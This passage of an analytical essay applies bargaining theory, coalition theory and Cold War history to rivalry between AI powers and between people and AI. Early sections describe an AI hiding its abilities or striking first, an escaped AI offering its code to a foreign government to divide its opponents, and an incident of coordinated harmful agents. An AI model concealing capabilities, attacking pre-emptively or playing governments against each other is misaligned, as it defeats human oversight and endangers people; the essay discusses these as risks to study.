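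Binding promises are the hardest requirement. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) applies the bargaining theory of war to people and AGI. A war would be costly for both, so both should prefer a settlement, even if their goals conflict. But Goldstein considers two causes of failed bargaining especially likely. People and AI may misjudge each other, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning hard to interpret. They may also be unable to trust each other's promises, because AI could suddenly become much more powerful. And they may lack the shared conventions that help states limit their wars, such as stopping at a river or border.

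The earlier model of the commitment problem gives an idea of how little growth in an AI's power people could safely tolerate. Suppose that people would have a 95 per cent chance of defeating an AI this year, but would lose a tenth of what is at stake every year afterwards by fighting. If they value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, they should attack now if their chance of winning will fall by more than 1.7 percentage points in a year. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its abilities or strike first. Rendall and colleagues describe the same trap, in which people and AI might each attack out of fear even if both would prefer to cooperate.

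If the AI were so useful that people would lose half of what is at stake by defeating it, they could tolerate a fall of 6.1 points. Usefulness therefore makes an early conflict less likely, but it also gives people a reason to keep waiting until they can no longer win.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and allowing AI systems to take part in democratic institutions. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts that courts would enforce. An AI that could gain by trading would have less reason to fight. But a court can bind only a party weaker than the state that enforces its rulings, and property would give the AI more resources. The scheme is therefore most reliable while AI is weak enough for people to control without it.

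It is also unclear who would be making the promise. Russia took over the Soviet Union's arms treaties, but a company may replace its AI model within months, and the new version might not keep the old one's promises. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were organised enough to do harm, but their coordinator had no power to bind all the others to an agreement with OpenAI.

### Could a shared danger unite rivals?

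Fear of the Soviet Union brought the United States and China together in the 1970s, although they had fought each other in Korea and disagreed about almost everything else. Some people hope that fear of uncontrolled AI could do the same for today's rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of keeping AI safe. Similarly, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

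Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. If states understand the danger, each prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects the others to. That is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the others do.

But the Soviet Union was a separate country, with troops that both Washington and Beijing could see. The danger from AI would come from each country's own projects, which are also meant to make it stronger. Smallpox is a closer comparison in this respect, because one of the countries fighting it also tried to make use of it. The superpowers worked together to eradicate the disease, and the World Health Organization declared success in 1980. Yet the Soviet military was growing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States.

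Rivals may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race partly because a healthy lead would give it time to slow down and make its AI safe. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

Suppose, for example, that mutual restraint is worth 0 to each of two governments. Building superintelligence first is worth 10 if the AI stays under control, and losing the race to a rival that controls its AI is worth −10. If an AI escapes, everyone loses 100, whoever built it. If both governments race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one government's expected result under two sets of beliefs.

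| This government | Its rival | It puts both risks of escape at 20% | It puts its own risk at 2% and its rival's at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | −12 | 7.8 |
| Holds back | Races | −28 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −20 | −10.1 |

If both governments put the risk from either country's AI at 20 per cent, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If each thinks its own AI is much safer than its rival's, racing is better whatever the rival does. Fear of the rival's AI then gives each government another reason to finish first.

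Sharing safety research has a similar drawback. If it cut both risks to 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth 4.5, so a government that would have held back at 20 per cent might race. The research would still be worth having, because a race at 5 per cent is much less dangerous than one at 20 per cent, but it would not replace an agreement to hold back.

More AI powers would make restraint harder, because the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for all. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging its AI to be safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 36 per cent with two powers, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five.

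Governments could agree about the risk if a serious failure happened in public and did limited damage. Beijing and Washington could both read METR's account of the Hugging Face incident, for example. But each might conclude that the other's laboratories were careless, and it might be impossible to contain a failure large enough to convince everyone.

An escaped AI could also try to divide its opponents. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that the AI might send its own code and engineering instructions to a foreign government with little to lose, and promise to help that government dominate the world. Washington refused Moscow's 1970 proposal for joint action against a third nuclear power because it had more to gain from China. A government losing the AI race might find an AI's offer much harder to refuse.

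## Could a third power still play two rivals against each other?

A third power could still benefit from a rivalry between two stronger ones, but with AI it would have less time to bargain and a poorer idea of what its support was worth. The United States took almost three years to exploit the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. If one AI power's strength doubled every year while its two rivals' strength stayed the same, it could go from slightly ahead of each to stronger than both together in just under a year.

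### What the pivot could ask for

From 1972 the United States was the triangle's pivot, on better terms with both Moscow and Beijing than they were with each other. Each had to worry that Washington would side with the other, so each had a reason to offer Washington something. Moscow had been putting off a summit with Nixon, but it invited him less than a month after he announced in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing.

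The pivot could even benefit from an offer it refused. Dittmer quotes the scholar Coral Bell, who wrote that American officials snubbed Soviet hints in 1969 about attacking China, and that the Chinese government learned of both the hints and the snub. By the end of the 1970s, China was making its own offers. A Chinese military official told visiting American senators that Beijing favoured a US naval build-up in the Pacific and would welcome port calls by the Seventh Fleet.

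The United States could play the Soviet Union and China against each other because they feared each other more than either feared the United States. Once they began to repair relations in 1982, American support mattered less to both. For the strategy to work, they also needed a rough idea of everyone's strength, so they could judge how much American help would matter, and enough time to bargain before the balance of power changed.

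### Who allies with whom

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory to predict which two members of a group of three will ally. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates it mathematically. In the theory, a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to. Each member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none. An alliance's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

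Suppose countries A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, so any two together are stronger than the third. If two of them ally, both control the third, and the stronger ally also controls the weaker one. The table shows how many other countries each would control.

| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An alliance of A and B would not last, because B and C would both do better together. Caplow therefore expected C to join either A or B, though he could not tell from his assumptions which it would choose. This makes C, the weakest country, the only one sure of being on the winning side.

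Other strengths give other alliances.

| Strengths of A, B and C | Predicted alliance |
|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | C with either A or B |
| 5, 4, 4 | B with C |
| 5, 5, 4 | C with either A or B |
| 7, 4, 3 | A with either B or C |
| 8, 4, 3 | none |

In the last row, A is stronger than the other two combined, so it does not need an ally. A weaker country can win A's support only by offering something other than its own strength.

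Caplow's predictions depend on what we count as strength. The United States had more warheads in 1970 than the Soviet Union and China combined, and in 1980 the Soviet Union had more than the other two combined. Applied to warheads, Caplow's theory would predict no alliance in either year. China's few hundred warheads could have decided which side had more only briefly, around 1978, when the Soviet total passed the American one, so China's value to Washington lay in something other than its warheads.

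### How long the weaker two can hold the strongest

If B and C stand still at 4 and 3, A outweighs them together once its own strength passes 7. If A starts at 5 and doubles every T years, that takes

T × log₂(7/5) ≈ 0.49T years.

B and C would have about six months if A doubles every year, and 2.4 years if it doubles every five. Even the slower case leaves less time than the American opening to China took. They would have three years only if A grew by no more than 12 per cent a year. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 1970s.

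In reality, B and C would grow too. If A doubled every four months and they doubled every five, A would need about ten months to outgrow them. If all three grew at the same rate, A would never outgrow them, however fast that rate was. These rates describe growth in military strength, not in test scores.

C's help still has some value once A reaches 7. We can measure that value with the contest formula from the discussion of small AI forces, where the exponent m sets how reliably the stronger side wins. The table shows how many percentage points higher A's chance of beating B would be if C joined A instead of B.

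| A's strength | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 10 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 11 | 4 |

If the stronger side wins reliably, C can demand very large concessions at first and almost none two doublings later. It would do best to settle early, whereas a pivot usually wants to delay, because Dittmer's pivot gains by keeping both rivals waiting.

### When nobody knows the order

Unlike the members of Caplow's triads, AI powers may not know which of them is strongest. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

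Suppose the best estimates are still 5, 4 and 3, but each has a 90 per cent interval from half the estimate to twice it, about as wide as the interval for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. If the errors are independent and lognormal, there is a 35 per cent chance that B is really stronger than A, and almost a one-in-four chance that A is already stronger than the other two combined.

Mistaken beliefs change which alliances can form.

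- If A and B each think they are the strongest, each expects to be the senior partner in an alliance of the two. The one alliance that Caplow ruled out becomes possible, and may last until one of them learns the truth.
- If A and B each think they are second, neither wants the other and both court C, whose price goes up.
- If C wrongly thinks that A has reached 8, it sees no point in joining B, and A goes unopposed although the two could still have held it.

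The last mistake is the most dangerous for B, because B may be counting on help that C has decided is useless. A also has an obvious reason to encourage this mistake by exaggerating its progress, as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet progress on missiles in 1959.

### Are three powers stable?

Two political scientists reached opposite conclusions about whether the third power in such a system is likely to survive.

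*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) models states that can attack one another and absorb the loser's resources. Systems of two to five states could all be stable, but in one well-defined sense three was the most stable number. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) explains the reasoning. With three states, if A took over B, C could not make up the difference, so C has to help B. A can anticipate this and has little reason to attack.

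Wagner also found that unequal powers could be more stable than equal ones, and that binding agreements could make the system less stable. Two attackers may want to divide a victim, but each fears that the other will take more than its share, and this mistrust helps protect the victim. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which they see as an opportunity for both cooperation and coercion. By Wagner's reasoning, such commitments could also help two powers divide a third.

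Randall Schweller argued in 1993 that three roughly equal powers are dangerously unstable, because any two can ally against the third, which has nobody else to turn to. His main case was the Second World War. *Reconsiderations* (Peter T., 2016), a review of his later book on the subject, explains that Schweller treated the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany as the three leading powers of the late 1930s. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland. Wagner's third power would have rescued the victim, but Stalin did not, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later.

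Much of the disagreement is about what states want. Wagner's third power foresees that it may be the next victim. Schweller distinguished states content with the existing order from those that wanted to overturn it, and a state that wants to overturn it may prefer a share of the spoils now. So a triangle of AI powers would be safer if none of them hoped to dominate the others, but that is hard to assume in a race for superintelligence.

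Peter T. objects that Schweller's theory also assumes states can judge one another's power. Schweller's figures combined industry, population and armed forces, and they put Britain well behind Germany in the 1930s. But Britain had the larger navy, an empire to draw on and access to the Atlantic. A single number can't show that Germany was stronger at the start of a war but Britain might be stronger by the end. The same problem would arise in comparing a country with the best AI model to one with the most factories.

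Motin sides with Schweller and tests the idea on three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. In these three-power systems, he counts nine wars involving most of the great powers in 174 years, or one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in two-power systems and every 39 in systems with more than three. Nine wars are too few to be sure of the difference. Assuming they occurred at random, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every 10 years to one every 42. These states also had no nuclear weapons, and a secure nuclear force makes it far harder for two powers to destroy a third.

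Motin's account of alliances is more useful here, because it suggests that the weakest power may have less choice than Caplow thought. Suppose that the winners divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own. If C helps A defeat B, it ends up with 4.5 against A's 7.5. If it helps B defeat A, it ends up with 5.1 against B's 6.9. C is therefore stronger, and closer in strength to its partner, if it joins B. So its threat to join A is not believable, and B need not offer much for its support.

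This is why Motin doubts that Washington could now win Russia's support against China, as it once won China's support against the Soviet Union. He admits that geography is the best argument against his view, since Russia shares a long border with China and is separated from the United States by an ocean. Geography mattered in the 1970s too, when China feared the neighboring Soviet Union more than the United States across the Pacific.

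### Allies that can copy their strength

Cold War allies could lend each other bases or share intelligence, but they could not double a partner's strength overnight. An AI power could come closer to doing so by handing over its model weights. The alliance would then shift the balance of power by making the partner stronger, as well as by combining the strength the two already had.

In Wagner's model, a threatened state might try to save itself by giving some of its resources to one of its attackers. Wagner points out that this would change the outcome only if the transfer was complete before the other attacker could make a counter-offer. Territory and factories change hands slowly enough to allow a counter-offer, but an AI model can change hands in hours. The giver also keeps its own copy of the model, whereas Wagner's states lose what they give away.

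Suppose, as an extreme case, that a country's strength depends entirely on its model, and that A, B and C again have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. If B gives its model to C, the strengths become 5, 4 and 4, and Caplow would expect only B and C to ally. B is no longer the senior partner, but it has secured its ally, and their combined strength rises from 7 to 8. If A's strength doubles every year, A will outgrow the two of them in about eight months instead of six.

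If A gives its model to C, the strengths become 5, 4 and 5. C, which was A's weak friend, is now its equal and rival, and the theory predicts that B will join either A or C against the other.

The second-strongest power therefore has more reason than the strongest to share its models. This fits the present pattern, in which Chinese companies publish many of their best models and American companies mostly keep theirs private, though commercial motives probably explain more of the pattern than this incentive does. A shortage of chips in C would also reduce the effect.

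A country cannot take back model weights it has given away, so a leader will usually prefer to keep a model on its own servers and let its allies use it there, because it can cut off their access at any time. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how an American export-control order in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that had built its defences on either model would have lost them without warning.

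### What could a third power offer?

In the 1970s China could offer listening posts, port calls and an army that tied down Soviet divisions. A third country today is more likely to offer chips, the machines that make them, energy or sites for data centres. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* argues that a middle power may need to make a strategic contribution of this kind before an ally gives it access to models that matter for security.

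The Dutch company ASML's chip-printing machines look like a third power's strongest source of leverage. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tested how much leverage they gave the Dutch by interviewing senior former officials from both sides of a negotiation between 2022 and 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines. The Dutch government agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June. In October the United States extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch-made machines, and the Dutch later adopted matching controls.

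None of the former American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had held Washington back. They had mostly wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them, and several thought in hindsight they should have pushed harder. ASML's machines depend on American technology, including a light source made in San Diego, so the Netherlands could not cut off the United States without ruining ASML.

Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace what it supplies, would lose more than the supplier if the relationship ended, and could not force the supplier to give way by escalating. China did well by this standard in 1972. No other country could tie down as many Soviet divisions. China also had nuclear weapons and had lived under an American trade embargo for two decades, so Washington had little left to threaten it with. The Netherlands fails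 the last condition because it depends on the United States for both defence and parts.

Energy may be a better source of leverage. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* says energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and could then give middle powers their greatest leverage. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy data centres need. The paper recommends that countries specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capabilities with one another, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

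A host country can threaten to switch off a data centre or seize its chips, but it could carry out that threat only once, because it would then lose access to the next generation of chips. Data centres are also easier to replace than China's border with the Soviet Union was, since they can be built in other countries.

Some countries could bargain with their neutrality. *Tri-polar Deterrence* (Zagare, 2025) distinguishes challengers that act independently, challengers that act as one, and a second challenger that moves only if the first has already upset the existing order. In the last case, a promise to stay out could be very valuable to the defender. Russia could make such a promise during a crisis over Taiwan even if it had no advanced AI models. The promise would be hard to enforce, though, because Russia would be most tempted to break it once the United States was fighting.

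A weaker country may not receive what it was promised, whatever it offers in return. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls an alliance with a superpower in the race to superintelligence a "Vassal's Wager". For the ally to benefit, the patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even then, the commitment problem arises again, because the ally would have no recourse if the patron broke its promises.

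MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think that such bargains are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. After the race, the winner has no reason to share. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers keep a nuclear second-strike capability to improve their bargaining position, though only a few of them have nuclear weapons. It also relays a proposal for enforcing a deal by putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

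### From three powers to five

A would-be pivot has more relationships and possible alignments to track when there are more powers. Three powers form three pairs and can divide into blocs in five ways: all separate, all together, or any one of the three pairs against the remaining country. Five powers form 10 pairs and can divide in 52 ways, 15 of which have exactly two blocs. The pivot in a triangle has to watch only one relationship between other countries, while a pivot among five powers has to watch six, any of which may change while it is negotiating.

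Each of the weaker players also matters less when there are more powers. A country is decisive if joining a group would lift that group's strength above half the total. If A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, each is decisive for half of the possible groups of other countries, so C has as much bargaining power as A. If D and E join with strengths of 2 and 1, C is decisive for only 6 of the 16 possible groups, while A is decisive for 10.

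| Country | Strength | Decisive among three | Decisive among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 63% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 38% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 38% |
| D | 2 | – | 13% |
| E | 1 | – | 13% |

The newcomers have made A more important and B and C less so. But if C, D and E acted together, their combined strength of 6 would outweigh A. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence from being developed, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. Under a more modest Brookings plan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share computing power, research and large training runs, and agree to buy from one another.

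They would have trouble acting together. European governments are still competing over where to put data centres and whose companies should lead. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so depends on American permission.

The superpowers are also trying to stop other countries from playing both sides. The United States leads Pax Silica, a pact on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026 with 29 members, and it had 38 by mid-August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Kazakhstan joined both. That month Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives". It is not clear whether Washington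 sent it. Brookings points out that the draft does not name China and could apply equally to an independent bloc of middle powers.

A complete split would be hard to enforce. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict the supply of hardware but cannot stop software from crossing borders. A country can buy American chips and run Chinese open-weight models on them. This lets it hedge, but it gives neither superpower much reason to offer anything for its loyalty, since the models are free to everyone.

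### Two leaders and everyone else

There may be no third power strong enough to be a pivot. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was almost $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. The European Union's programme for large AI data centres is backed by up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion. By South Korea's count, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and South Korea 8.

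If that gap lasts, the American–Soviet rivalry is a better guide than the triangle. Much of the Cold War itself may also be better described as a two-power rivalry. In Motin's view, China's forces were too weak at the time for it to count as a great power. Hudson Institute's *The new nuclear age* describes the nuclear order as a two-power system from the first Soviet test until China's present build-up.

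If the two-leader view is right, deterrence would be simpler, since each leader would have only one main rival to watch or blame. But the balance between them would be less secure, because no third power could help the one that fell behind. The American figures are also so much larger than the Chinese ones that there might eventually be a single leader.

Smaller countries could still bargain, as many did in the Cold War. Egypt turned to the Soviet Union after the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam in 1956. It expelled its Soviet military advisers in 1972, and by the end of the decade it was one of the largest recipients of American aid. Egypt benefited from both superpowers without being part of the strategic triangle. Kazakhstan is now attracting investment from both the United States and China, although Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes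 its position as very precarious. Kazakhstan can change sides more easily than Japan or the Netherlands, but neither superpower would be much weaker if it did.
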